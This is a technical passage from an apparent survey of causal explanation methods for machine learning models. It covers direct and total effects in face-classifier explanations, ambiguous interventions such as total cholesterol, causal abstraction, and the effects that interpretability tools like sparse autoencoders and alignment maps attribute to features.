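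Everything above is about natural effects. Fixing $S_1$ at one value for everybody still lets $S_2$ vary with its own noise, so if the feature and $S_2$ interact, the controlled effects for $S_1$ and $S_2$ are different quantities, even when the natural effects are equal.

When two lists are equivalent, an analyst can choose the one that is cheaper to measure or gives the more precise estimate. The circuit data have only 29 observations, and the standard error of the direct effect is about 0.20 with $S_1$, 0.13 with both measurements and 0.11 with $S_2$ alone. $S_2$ alone is the best choice, but even then an estimate of $-0.063$ is well within one standard error of zero. In a linear chain like this one, the mediator nearer to the output gives the smaller standard error. Kuroki showed that this rule can fail when the variables are discrete.

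## The case for total effect, from explanations of face classifiers

An analyst can use Kuroki's theorems to determine when two lists of mediators give the same direct effect, but someone who reads only the finished explanation usually sees neither the list used nor the graph behind it. Bjøru and colleagues concluded that explanations should rely on total effects because readers need to know less about the causal model to interpret them. They make this argument in a few paragraphs near the end of their paper, referring to a system they had built to compute such effects for face classifiers.

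### How the system computes an effect

The system has three parts:

- a causal model over concepts, which for the age classifier are age, gender, makeup, gray hair and glasses
- a generator, which turns the concepts and some residual information into an image
- the classifier, which turns the image into a prediction

The residual information is everything in the image that the concepts don't describe, such as the background. Bjøru and colleagues assume that it is independent of the concepts, because otherwise changing a concept should also change the residual, and the system has no equation for that. They also assume that the generator can run backwards, so an image determines its concepts and its residual.

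They chose the concepts from CelebA's 40 attributes, taking those that correlate most with the attribute the classifier predicts. They then used an algorithm to search the data for dependences between these concepts, and a large language model to set the direction of the causal arrows. For the generator, they trained StarGAN, a network that redraws a photograph to fit a new list of attributes while otherwise staying close to the original. As a shortcut, they used the whole original photograph as the residual, although it also contains the concepts. Their two classifiers, one for age and one for attractiveness, had accuracies above 80%.

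Suppose we ask whether the classifier would call a certain young woman old if she were old. In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) describe the usual three steps for answering such a question, known as abduction, action and prediction. We infer the noise terms from the photograph, set age to "old", and recompute everything downstream using the inferred noise. The photograph doesn't fully determine the noise, since a dark-haired young woman may or may not be someone who would go gray. We therefore get several possible faces, each with a probability, and the answer is the combined probability of the faces that the classifier calls old:

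$$P(Y_{x'} = 1 \mid \text{photo}) = \sum_m P(M_{x'} = m \mid x, m_0, r)\; I\big[h(\alpha(x', m, r, w)) = 1\big].$$

Here $M$ stands for gray hair and glasses together, and $m_0$ for their values in the photograph. $r$ stands for the concepts that age does not affect (gender and makeup), and $w$ is the residual. $\alpha$ is the generator, $h$ is the classifier, and $I[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For a group of photographs, the system averages the results.

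The quantity on the left is a probability of sufficiency, the probability that setting a feature to a new value would have changed the output, given what was observed. For a binary feature and a binary output, it is

$$PS = P(Y_1 = 1 \mid X = 0, Y = 0).$$

The probability of sufficiency is the total effect of age among young people whom the classifier calls young. They all start with the output 0, so the average change in their output is the share whose output becomes 1. This effect can differ from the total effect in the whole population because it leaves out the young people whom the classifier already calls old.

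Many explanation methods change one concept and leave the others as they are, as if the concepts were independent. The sum in the formula above then reduces to the one term for the face with the photograph's original hair and glasses. The result, $I[h(\alpha(x', m_0, r, w)) = 1]$, is either 0 or 1. This is a natural direct effect because hair and glasses keep their original values.

"Direct" here means that the influence doesn't pass through another named concept, although it still passes through the pixels. *Causal Post-hoc Explainable AI*, a thesis from the same university, instead describes methods that study input features as measuring direct effects, and methods that study real-world concepts as measuring indirect ones. By that usage, even the influence of age with hair and glasses held fixed would be indirect.

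### One photograph, worked through

The clearest result comes from a photograph of a young woman who wears makeup and has neither gray hair nor glasses. The classifier labels her young. If she were old, she could have gray hair, glasses, both or neither, and Bjøru and colleagues generated all four faces. The classifier labeled three of them old, but it still labeled the old face with neither gray hair nor glasses young.

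The direct effect of age for this photograph is therefore 0. The total effect is the probability that she would have gray hair or glasses if she were old, which the paper gives as 0.121.

By the rules for gray hair in the first section, the chance that she would be gray is $(0.071 + 0.003)/0.999 \approx 0.074$. The paper lists no such rules for glasses, but we can infer the chance $g$ that she would wear them. In the causal model, the noise terms for hair and glasses are independent, so

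$$1 - (1 - 0.074)(1 - g) = 0.121,$$

which gives $g \approx 0.051$.

Bjøru and colleagues also computed the answer without using her present hair and glasses as evidence. They set age to "old", drew new values for both mediators from the distribution for women like her, and got 0.137. Hair explains almost none of the difference between the two answers, since dropping the evidence raises the chance of gray hair only from 0.074 to 0.075. The chance of glasses must therefore rise from about 0.051 to about 0.067. If nobody gives up glasses with age, these figures imply that about 1.7% of such women already wear glasses when young. This woman isn't wearing glasses in the photograph, so she is less likely to wear them when old. As a rough check, the test set has 986 women without gray hair whom the classifier called young, and 15 of them (1.5%) wore glasses.

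Both 0.121 and 0.137 are total effects, because both let hair and glasses respond to age. The first is the effect for this particular woman, and the second is the effect for a randomly drawn woman with the same makeup, placed in the same picture. An explanation of one photograph should use 0.121, but that number is harder to get. We can calculate 0.137 from how often old women have gray hair and glasses. For 0.121, we also need to know how a person's glasses when old relate to the same person's glasses when young, and no dataset of single photographs contains that information.

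For this reason, the paper also gives the range of answers across all equations compatible with the graph and the data, which for this woman is 0.121 to 0.138. At the upper end, none of the women who wear glasses when young would wear them when old. All the old wearers then come from the women who don't wear them when young, so $g$ rises to $0.067/0.983 \approx 0.068$ and the total effect to 0.138. The range reflects uncertainty about the equations but doesn't include sampling error.

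The range is narrow because her photograph is ordinary. Suppose instead that a young woman already has gray hair, as 0.1% of young women and 7.5% of old women do in this model. These rates are compatible with every gray-haired young woman staying gray if she were old, and also with none of them staying gray, so the range for the probability that she would stay gray runs from 0 to 1. Bjøru and colleagues warn more generally that for rare observations, two causal models that both fit the data can give opposite explanations, each with certainty.

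Although the direct effect is 0, part of the total effect of 0.121 probably comes from interaction between age and the changes in hair and glasses. In the AND example of the first section, the direct and indirect effects were both 0, and the total effect came from interaction. Here, adding glasses without changing age almost never changed the classifier's output from "young" to "old" (0.002 across the test group), yet glasses were enough once the woman's face had aged. Gray hair without a change of age was enough for 18.1% of the women. The paper doesn't give the prediction for this woman with gray hair and a young face, so we can't tell how much of her 0.121 is indirect effect and how much is interaction.

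### Results for groups

The group results come from a test set of 2,000 images. The table compares the total effect with the effect of an independent intervention.

| Change | Total effect | Range over possible equations | Mediators held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, for the woman above | 0.121 | 0.121 to 0.138 | 0.0 |
| Age, for young people classified as young | 0.972 | 0.970 to 0.973 | 0.966 |
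| Makeup, for young women without makeup classified as not attractive | 0.410 | 0.401 to 0.442 | 0.353 |

Bjøru and colleagues do not state how many images the two group rows cover, but they do give counts for gray hair. The classifier called 1,505 people without gray hair young, and giving them gray hair changed the prediction for 31.8%. The share was 58.0% for the 519 men and 18.1% for the 986 women. It was higher for people with glasses, at 81.4% for men and 40.0% for women, but those groups contained only 43 men and 15 women.

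For age, the total and direct effects differ by 0.006. When the generator makes a face old but leaves hair and glasses unchanged, the classifier classifies it as old in 96.6% of cases, probably because of wrinkles, bags under the eyes and other signs that aren't in the vocabulary. The mediators can therefore add little to the effect.

Does this mean that gray hair hardly matters for the effect of age? We can estimate the natural indirect effect through hair, where the face stays young and only the hair changes as it would with age. The hair rules give a chance of turning gray of 0.223 for men and 0.074 for women, and gray hair would then change the prediction with probability 0.580 or 0.181. Weighting by 519 men and 986 women gives

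$$\frac{519 \times 0.223 \times 0.580 + 986 \times 0.074 \times 0.181}{1505} \approx 0.053.$$

This estimate is rough, because the 1,505 people are selected by hair colour and the group in the table by age, though the two groups should overlap heavily. Still, 0.053 is about nine times 0.006. For most people whose classification gray hair would have changed to "old", wrinkles change it anyway, as in the OR example. An auditor who subtracted the direct effect from the total and concluded that hair colour was harmless would miss this, because it can't be learned from either number in the age row of the table, only by changing the hair separately.

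The difference is larger for makeup. In the causal graph for the attractiveness classifier, makeup affects whether a person appears to have a pointy nose and arched eyebrows. Giving young women a pointy nose changed the prediction from "not attractive" to "attractive" in 35.0% of cases, while arched eyebrows did so in only 3.4%. Changing makeup while holding the other two concepts fixed changes the prediction in 35.3% of cases. Letting them respond to makeup raises this to 41.0%. The total effect exceeds the direct effect whichever equations one chooses, since even the lowest value in the range is 40.1%.

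That conclusion still requires the graph to be right. If makeup and the "pointy nose" label are correlated in CelebA for another reason, such as both being more common in certain kinds of photographs, then makeup doesn't change the nose. In that case, the arrow from makeup to "pointy nose" should be removed, and the total effect of makeup falls to 0.353. The range doesn't cover this possibility, because it keeps the graph fixed.

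### The argument from three vocabularies

The argument itself compares three vocabularies for explaining the age classifier. They resemble the rows of the linear example in the previous section.

With age as the only concept, the graph is age → image → prediction, and the whole effect of age counts as direct. Adding gray hair and glasses as concepts makes part of the effect indirect, and an independent intervention on age misses that part. If the concepts include every physical feature through which age can show in a photograph, age affects the image only through those features, so its direct effect is 0.

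According to Bjøru and colleagues, the total influence of age is the same in all three cases, which makes it "a reliable measure independent of abstraction". The direct influence ranges from the full total effect down to 0, so they call it inconsistent. The proof in the previous section shows that they are right for causal models in which the smaller vocabularies come from the largest one by marginalization. The proof also covers the probability of sufficiency for age in a group, because marginalization preserves what would have happened to each individual.

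But the paper does not measure this invariance. It reports numbers for the age classifier only with the middle vocabulary, and does not recompute 0.972 with age alone or with a fuller list of physical features. The figures for independent intervention show that direct and total effects differ within one vocabulary, but not that the total effect stays the same across vocabularies.

### What the generator has to do

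In the proof, removing gray hair from the model means substituting its equation into the next one. In the system, the next equation is a trained network, so to remove gray hair and glasses from the vocabulary we have to train a new generator. It receives only the remaining concepts and the residual, and must learn to change hair and glasses when age changes.

Bjøru and colleagues think it plausible that a generator trained with age alone would learn to add gray hair, since age and gray hair are correlated in the data. When the vocabulary also includes gray hair, training discourages the generator from mixing it up with age. Invariance requires this separation, but there are reasons to doubt that training would achieve it exactly.

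One is that the residual may preserve the original hair. StarGAN receives the original photograph and learns to produce an image close to it. If wrinkles are enough to make a face look old, training does little to make the generator change the hair. Gray hair is then part of the residual, which the system holds fixed, and the supposed total effect of age becomes a direct effect. For the woman in the example, it would be 0 instead of 0.121. Gray hair in the residual would also violate the assumption that the residual is independent of age.

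The system could also make the opposite error and report the influence of gender as part of the total effect of age. A generator learns what goes with age in the photographs, whether or not age causes it. If the vocabulary contained only age, the generator could make a face look more like a man's or a woman's while aging it, which would bring back the correlation between age and gender that Bjøru and colleagues left out of their causal model. They acknowledge this risk for correlated concepts in general and recommend a sufficiently extensive vocabulary. So although the total effect may not depend on the choice of vocabulary in theory, a larger vocabulary is safer in practice.

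A single photograph poses a more basic difficulty because, with age as the only concept, the formula has no mediators to sum over. The generator produces one old face and the classifier gives one prediction, so the probability of sufficiency must be 0 or 1 and can't be 0.121. The causal model would put the missing uncertainty into the residual, which would have to include whether this woman would go gray with age. A photograph of her at a young age doesn't show that, so the generator can't recover it by running backwards. For a group, the average might still be correct if the generator turned the hair gray in the right share of faces, about 22% for men and 7% for women.

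A generator with random noise could produce several old faces from one photograph. Rasal and colleagues infer a distribution over a high-level part of the noise, then hold that part fixed while generating the new image. One could draw several values from this distribution, classify each resulting face and average the predictions. Their own formula averages the images instead, which would blend gray and dark hair into an intermediate shade. They also found a trade-off between preserving the person's identity and following the causal model faithfully. This trade-off affects gray hair, because a generator can treat dark hair as part of the person's identity or as something that age should change.

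Under the third vocabulary, the picture should not change if age goes from young to old while every physical feature stays fixed. But StarGAN's training rewards pictures in which another classifier recognizes the new age. The generator would therefore probably alter something when asked for an old face with every feature of a young one, and the direct effect would be above 0.

Bjøru and colleagues checked their generator by looking at its images. Rasal and colleagues measure whether redrawing an image without changing any concept returns the same image, whether reversing a change restores the original, and whether separate predictors recognize the new concept value. These checks would find some faults, but a generator that aged every face and never changed the hair could pass them all. To test the invariance, one should also run a gray-hair classifier on the aged faces and compare the share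 with gray hair to the share the causal model predicts.

Redrawing an image may affect the results even when no concept is changed. In December 2025, Bjøru and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions of an image that count most towards a prediction, to the photograph of the woman in the example. It highlighted the area around her eyes. For the journal version of February 2026, they replaced the original photographs with versions redrawn by the generator with unchanged concepts, to avoid copyright problems. Grad-CAM then highlighted parts of the background. The redrawing probably changed details to which either the classifier or Grad-CAM is sensitive. All the effects in the table are computed from redrawn images, so small changes of this kind could affect them too.

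A direct test would train one generator for each vocabulary and compare the total effects on the same photographs. The effect of age on the age classifier would be a poor test case. It is already 0.966 with hair and glasses held fixed, so a generator that lost the whole indirect part would lower the total by only 0.006. Makeup would be better, because the same failure would lower its total effect from 0.410 to 0.353.

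### What the total effect takes from the world

Even with a perfect generator, the total effect depends on how the mediators respond to the feature. In CelebA, few women turn gray. Suppose we replace this with a more ordinary population, in which half of the women without gray hair when young have it when old. With the same photograph, the same classifier and the same chance of glasses, the total effect for the woman in the example becomes

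$$1 - 0.5 \times 0.949 \approx 0.53,$$

more than four times the original 0.121. The direct effect with hair and glasses held fixed remains 0, since it doesn't use the hair equation.

Which number better explains the classifier depends on what we want to know. To predict how the classifier would treat this woman in old age, we should include the hair equation and use the population she comes from. For comparing two classifiers, or checking whether an update changed one, the total effect is awkward because it can change when only our beliefs about hair have changed. Readers don't need the list of mediators to interpret the total effect, but they do need to know which population the causal model describes. If age is the only concept, the assumption about the population is in the generator's weights, where it is much harder to inspect than in a list of five probabilities.

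Other work supports the need for such assumptions. Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim showed that a model and observational data are not enough, in general, to answer counterfactual questions about the model's predictions, whether the model is a black box or built on concepts. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* notes a related problem, that explanations often assume the features and the prediction have no hidden common causes. This assumption fails for high-level features such as age. If older celebrities sit for different kinds of photographs than younger ones, the background is related to age without being caused by it, and the residual is no longer independent of the concepts.

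### Concept interventions in 2026

The journal version repeats the argument and the numbers without adding a second vocabulary. Two papers from May 2026 also explain image classifiers by changing concepts, though neither responds to the case for total effects. *OCCAM* (2026) describes a method that removes one concept at a time from a picture and treats the change in the classifier's output as that concept's causal influence. The method proposes concepts separately for each image instead of using a fixed vocabulary.

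Removing a concept from a picture while leaving the rest unchanged measures a direct effect. If we erase a lamp from a photograph but keep the light it casts on the wall, the result shows what the lamp's own pixels contribute, not how the classifier would respond to the room without the lamp. If the editing tool also darkened the wall, the result would be closer to a total effect. The measured effect therefore depends on the editing tool, just as it depends on the generator in the face example.

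Canizales (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, looks for the smallest sets of concepts that are causally relevant to a prediction, using erasure to establish relevance. Working with sets helps when concepts interact. Making the woman in the example old, without changing her hair or whether she wears glasses, would not change the prediction. Adding glasses to her young face probably wouldn't either, but old age and glasses together do. A search over sets can find this combination without a causal graph, but it can't determine how likely she is to wear glasses when she is old. The 0.121 adds that information.

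## When the total effect also depends on the abstraction

Besides leaving out a mediator, one can make a causal model coarser by combining several variables into one, for instance by adding them up, or several values of a variable into one, as a yes-or-no label for age does. The proof that marginalization preserves total effects assumes that the feature and its values stay the same. If the feature combines more detailed variables or values, "setting the feature" can mean several different actions, which may have different effects.

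### Two kinds of cholesterol

Total cholesterol is the standard example. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol lowers it. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers once treated total cholesterol as the important variable and ran experiments with diets that changed it. Some experiments found that a higher total raised the risk, and others that it lowered the risk.

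Suppose, in invented units, that

$$\text{total} = \text{LDL} + \text{HDL}, \qquad \text{risk} = \text{LDL} - \text{HDL} + U.$$

The total effect of raising total cholesterol by 10 depends on how much of the change is in LDL and how much is in HDL. A diet that adds 10 to LDL raises risk by 10, one that adds 10 to HDL lowers risk by 10, and one that adds 5 to each leaves risk unchanged. A diet that adds 30 to LDL and takes 20 away from HDL also raises the total by 10, but it raises risk by 50. In general, adding $a$ to LDL and $10 - a$ to HDL changes risk by $2a - 10$, which can be any number.

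Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call a manipulation ambiguous when the value of the manipulated variable doesn't determine the values of the underlying causes. Their example uses probabilities, and the population shares below follow from their assumptions that 20% of people have high HDL, 40% have high LDL, and the two are independent.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of population | Probability of heart disease |
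|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.08 | 0.3 |

Setting the total to "medium" gives a probability of 0.1 or 0.8, so the total effect for someone who starts with a low total is $-0.3$ or $+0.4$. Among people observed to have a medium total, the probability is $(0.12 \times 0.1 + 0.32 \times 0.8)/0.44 \approx 0.61$.

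Spirtes and Scheines consider several ways to describe the effect of a medium total. One can report both numbers, put a prior probability on the two combinations, or say "can't tell". Using the population shares as the prior gives 0.61 again. They warn against reporting one of the two numbers as if it were the only one, which is what a randomized trial would do. One could not tell from the trial's data that a different drug with the same influence on total cholesterol would have given a different result.

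The ambiguity also depends on the outcome. In a second version of the example, the probability of heart disease is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 for a low, medium or high total, whichever kind of cholesterol makes up the total. Setting the total to "medium" now gives 0.3 regardless of how it is done. But HDL also causes another disease, with probability 0.9 when it is high and 0.2 when it is low, so the effect of a medium total on that disease is still ambiguous. The second version also depends on a numerical coincidence, since the two middle rows of the table must have exactly the same probability of heart disease.

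### Confounding that depends on the intervention

Adding variables up also makes it harder to distinguish a causal effect from a confounded correlation. In the linear example, suppose LDL and HDL are independent and normally distributed, and LDL has four times the variance of HDL. On average, people whose total is 10 higher then have 8 more LDL and 2 more HDL, so their risk is 6 higher.

A diet that added 8 to LDL and 2 to HDL would raise risk by the same 6, and an analyst who compared the trial with the survey would see no confounding. If the diet instead added 10 to HDL, the trial would show a change in risk of $-10$, and the analyst would suspect a hidden common cause of cholesterol and heart disease. The people and their biology are the same in both cases, so we can't say whether the relation between total cholesterol and risk is confounded until we specify how we would set the total.

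This can mislead algorithms that infer causes from data. In Spirtes and Scheines's example, HDL causes one further disease and LDL causes another. The two diseases are independent, but both correlate with total cholesterol. An algorithm that assumes all manipulations are unambiguous concludes that total cholesterol causes neither disease, because the diseases should be correlated if it caused either one. But raising total cholesterol through HDL raises the probability of the first disease from 0.2 to 0.9. If the algorithm allows for ambiguous manipulations, it returns "can't tell" for both diseases.

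*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) goes further and suggests that there may be no adequate causal graph over just total cholesterol and heart disease. The two variables correlate, which rules out a graph without an arrow between them. The paper argues that, under one reading of what it means to perform an intervention, a graph with an arrow in either direction is also invalid.

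*Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) keeps all the variables and treats the sum as a constraint instead of a causal equation. It also includes a third component, very-low-density lipoprotein. If we raise the total while the equations for all three components stay in force, the components no longer add up to the total and the model has no solution. To get a solution, we must disconnect at least one component from its own causes. If we disconnect all three and set only the total, the model has many solutions, which is the same ambiguity that Spirtes and Scheines described.

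### Maps between a detailed and a coarse model

When can we treat a coarse variable as a cause, then? Rubenstein and colleagues answer with two maps. The first, $\tau$, translates each state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one, for example by adding LDL and HDL. The second, $\omega$, translates each allowed intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the coarse one. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention $i$,

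$$\tau\big(P_{\text{detailed}}^{\,do(i)}\big) = P_{\text{coarse}}^{\,do(\omega(i))}.$$

On the left, we intervene in the detailed model and then describe the outcome in coarse terms. On the right, we describe the intervention in coarse terms and then run the coarse model. The two sides must give the same probabilities.

Suppose two detailed interventions $i$ and $j$ stand for the same coarse one, so that $\omega(i) = \omega(j)$. The right-hand sides are then identical, so the left-hand sides must be too. Therefore, all detailed interventions that stand for one coarse intervention must have the same coarse outcome. Total cholesterol violates this consistency condition. Where the condition holds, the total effect of a coarse feature equals the effect of any detailed intervention that stands for it.

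Rubenstein and colleagues also require $\omega$ to preserve order. If one detailed intervention extends another by fixing further variables, its translation must extend the other's. In one of their examples, the coarse variable is the sum of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and $X_1$ is 1 unless someone intervenes. Setting $X_2$ to 0 makes the sum 1, and then also setting $X_1$ to 0 makes it 0. The second action adds to the first in the detailed model, but "set the sum to 0" contradicts "set the sum to 1", so someone reasoning with the coarse model would conclude the two actions can't be combined.

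Whether a transformation is exact depends on the list of allowed interventions. If everyone had the same HDL level and no diet on the list could change it, total cholesterol would have a well-defined effect of 1 per unit. Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that, in a linear model with several causes and several outcomes, averaging the causes and averaging the outcomes gives an exact transformation if each cause has the same summed effect on the outcomes. LDL and HDL don't meet this condition because their effects on the single outcome are $+1$ and $-1$.

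An analyst who can choose $\omega$ freely might choose one that makes the coarse model look good. Beckers and Halpern (2019) proposed definitions that derive $\omega$ from $\tau$ instead. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) restates these definitions for neural networks. A detailed intervention stands for a coarse one only if the states it allows translate to exactly the states the coarse one allows. Setting LDL to 130 and HDL to 50 therefore stands for setting the total to 180. Setting only LDL to 130 doesn't stand for setting the total to any value, because HDL can still vary. Beckers and Halpern's strong version also requires every intervention on the coarse model to have a counterpart in the detailed one.

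*Causal Abstraction* applies the same condition to models without probabilities, such as a trained network, and extends it to interventions that change only part of a variable, such as fixing the tens digit of a number while the original equation determines the other digits. This matters for networks because a single activation may carry parts of several features. The paper also defines approximate abstraction, which averages a chosen measure of error over a distribution of interventions. That distribution affects the result. If half of the diets add 10 to LDL and half add 10 to HDL, a predicted effect of 0 matches the average effect but is off by 10 for every diet.

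### Which operations keep the total effect

*Causal Abstraction* proves that marginalization, variable merge and value merge are enough to build any translation in which each coarse variable summarizes its own cluster of detailed ones. These three operations affect the total effect differently.

Marginalization, as shown earlier, preserves it in models without feedback, provided that the feature and the output stay in the model.

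A variable merge replaces several variables with one whose values are all their combinations, so it loses no information and preserves the effect of every joint setting. If we merge LDL and HDL into a pair, moving the pair from $(130, 50)$ to $(140, 50)$ still raises risk by 10. In the face example, merging gray hair and glasses into one mediator does not change the total effect of age. But if we merge a feature with one of its own mediators, we can no longer express the feature's total effect. For example, after merging age with gray hair, we can only set both together, so we cannot make the person old and let the hair respond. We can still compare a young face with dark hair to an old face with dark hair, but this gives a controlled direct effect.

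A value merge treats several values of a variable as one. Total cholesterol comes from a variable merge followed by a value merge, and the value merge causes the problem because it maps both $(140, 50)$ and $(130, 60)$ to 190. *Causal Abstraction* gives a simpler example. Let $X$ be 0 or 1 and let $Y = X + 2$. If we merge the two values of $X$ into one and keep the values of $Y$ separate, the merged value of $X$ doesn't determine whether $Y$ is 2 or 3.

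Merging values is harmless when they all have the same effect on every outcome in the model. The philosopher Stephen Yablo described a bird trained to peck at anything red. It pecks at a crimson target, but it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. Merging all shades of red into "red" loses nothing here, and "red" explains the pecking better than "crimson" does, because whether the target is red determines whether the bird pecks.

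Merging output values can change the size of the total effect, but doesn't make it ambiguous. If a feature raises a classifier's score from 0.3 to 0.4, and the classifier labels scores above 0.5 "old", the total effect is 0.1 on the score and 0 on the label.

The small network from the section on mediators, which computes the larger of two numbers, shows how much the choice of allowed interventions matters. After removing the third hidden unit, *Causal Abstraction* merges $h_1$ and $h_2$, which measure how much each input exceeds the other, into a pair. It then reduces the pair to a bit that is 1 if $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$ and 0 otherwise. The coarse model outputs $x_1$ if the bit is 1 and $x_2$ if it is 0. Raising $x_1$ from 3 to 5 while $x_2$ is 1 raises the output by 2 in both models, so the coarse model preserves the total effect of the input.

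The paper presents this coarse model as an abstraction of the network, but the arithmetic supports this only for interventions on the inputs. If the inputs are 3 and 1 and we overwrite $h_1$ and $h_2$ with 0 and 2, their values for the inputs 1 and 3, the network outputs $\tfrac{1}{2}(0 + 2 + 3 + 1) = 3$. In the coarse model, the bit becomes 0 and the output is $x_2 = 1$. The outputs differ because the value merge kept which number is larger but dropped the size of the difference, which the network's output depends on.

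### Age as a yes-or-no label

In the study of face classifiers, the age variable already merges values. The dataset labels a face "young" or not, so ages 20 and 39 may share a value, as may 55 and 85. This merge would be harmless if all ages with the same label had the same effect on the classifier and the other concepts, which is implausible for a classifier that has to place a boundary between young and old.

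Bjøru and colleagues explain that because the generator learned only two age categories, it produces a typical young face or a typical old one. Even when a photograph's label is kept at "young", the generator may make a very young person look older, or make someone near the border with "old" look younger.

They consider this especially harmful for misclassified photographs. Suppose a woman of 42 has the label "young", but the classifier predicts "old". When we ask what would happen if she wore glasses, the generator adds glasses but also makes her look 30, and the classifier now predicts "young". The explanation attributes the new prediction to the glasses, although the change in apparent age caused it. We could detect this by also having the generator redraw her without glasses. If the prediction changes there too, the glasses were not responsible. But the comparison shows the effect of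 glasses on a typical young face, which may differ from their effect on hers.

Bjøru and colleagues assumed the shift was negligible for the photographs they explained, but did not measure it. They expect that assumption to fail in more general use.

The value "old" is ambiguous too. The woman in the earlier worked example had a total effect of only 0.121 because her aged face alone did not change the prediction. An older "old" face might have changed it without any change to her hair or glasses, and her total effect would then have been 1. The 0.121 holds for the kind of old face that this generator draws, which the label "old" doesn't specify.

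### Features that change with the dictionary

People chose the values for age, but the features inside a language model often come from an algorithm. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct each of a model's activations accurately as a sum of only a few directions from a long list, called its dictionary. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a dictionary entry and give it a name, such as "animals". Bjøru and colleagues suggest using sparse autoencoders to find concepts for an explanation's vocabulary.

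The reward for using few entries can change what an entry with a given name stands for. Suppose the word "cat" produces the activation $a$ and the word "dog" produces $a + d$, where $a$ and $d$ are perpendicular unit vectors. A later part of the model computes an "animal" score, the component of the activation along $a$. We remove an entry by subtracting its contribution from the activation, and record how the animal score changes.

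| | Dictionary: $a$ | Dictionary: $a$, $d$ | Dictionary: $a$, $a + d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries used for "dog" | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction of "dog" | $a$ | $a + d$ | $a + d$ |
| Remove the "animal" entry, input "cat" | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Remove the "animal" entry, input "dog" | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remove the "dog" entry, input "dog" | no such entry | 0 | −1 |

Both two-entry dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the last one needs only one entry for "dog", so training favours it. In that dictionary, the animal entry is inactive on "dog" because the dog entry already includes its part of the activation, which is called feature absorption. If a quarter of the animal words in a text are "dog", the average effect of removing the animal entry is $-1$ with the first two dictionaries and $-0.75$ with the last.

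In a related case, feature splitting, the general entry disappears entirely. If every animal has its own direction in addition to $a$, a long enough dictionary can contain one combined entry for each animal and none for animals in general. The effect of "the animal feature" is then undefined until someone decides which entries belong to it.

The language model is the same throughout, and so is the effect of replacing "dog" with another word in the input. No mediators are added or removed between the activation and the score, so marginalization doesn't apply here. The change is in which variable the name "animals" refers to. With the last dictionary, removing the entries $a$ and $a + d$ together would bring the effect for "dog" back to $-1$, but it would also remove $d$ and so affect anything else in the model that responds to dogs.

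### When the map is too flexible

One can also start from an algorithm and search the network for its variables, rather than first extracting features with a sparse autoencoder and then looking for the algorithm. This involves learning an alignment map, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which should correspond to the algorithm's variables. To test the map, one runs the network on two inputs, replaces one of these coordinates in the first run with its value from the second, maps the result back to activations and lets the network finish. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's output then matches the algorithm's.

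Researchers have mostly used linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter and colleagues proved that if nonlinear maps are allowed, any network can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Two of these are that different inputs give different activations and that the layer's activations can produce every output.

For example, suppose a network receives a number $x$ from 0 to 3, copies it into one hidden unit, leaves a second unit at 0 and outputs the value of the first. One hypothesis is that the network computes two bits, $q$ and $p$, with $x = 2q + p$, and then combines them. A suitable map takes the activation $(2, 0)$ to $q = 1$ and $p = 0$. If we change $p$ to 1, the bits map back to $(3, 0)$ and the network outputs 3, as the hypothesis predicts. Every such test succeeds, although the network only copies a number.

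There are $4! = 24$ ways to assign the four numbers to the four combinations of two bits, and all of them pass, but they imply different effects for the bits. In the assignment above, changing the second bit from 0 to 1 always adds 1 to the output. If we instead assign 0, 3, 1 and 2 to the combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11, the same change adds 3 when the first bit is 0 and 1 when it is 1. The effect of $x$ on the output is the same under all 24 assignments. In Sutter and colleagues' formal version, the map also leaves the inputs unchanged and reads the output as the network's top choice. So the critique applies to the effects we attribute to variables inside the network, but not to the total effect of an input on the output.

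Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Flexible maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on this task with randomly initialized language models, which had not been trained. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest models of the Pythia family, which can't solve the task even after training. In another task, about whether pairs of objects are equal, earlier work with linear maps had found the first layer easier to align than later ones, but that difference disappeared with more powerful maps.

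Going back to linear maps works in the toy case. The four activations lie on a line, and a linear map keeps them on a line, but the four combinations of two bits are the corners of a square, so all 24 false hypotheses fail. However, Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, and a linear search could miss it. Lifting the restriction leaves no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy, a problem they call the non-linear representation dilemma.

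Another reply is to report how complex a map had to be. Sutter and colleagues found that as training progresses, simpler maps are enough for a perfect score on the sentence task, so the complexity needed can distinguish a trained model from a random one even when accuracy can't. A researcher can apply this by fitting the same class of maps to an untrained copy of the network. If the maps score as well on the copy, they are flexible enough to produce the score by themselves, and the effects measured through them can't be credited to what the network has learned.

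## Attributing a prediction to correlated input features

Many explanations divide a model's prediction among its input features, so that the shares add up to the prediction. These explanations are usually based on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the outcome of a cooperative game among its players. If some features influence others, we again have to decide whether to credit a feature for its effects through mediators.

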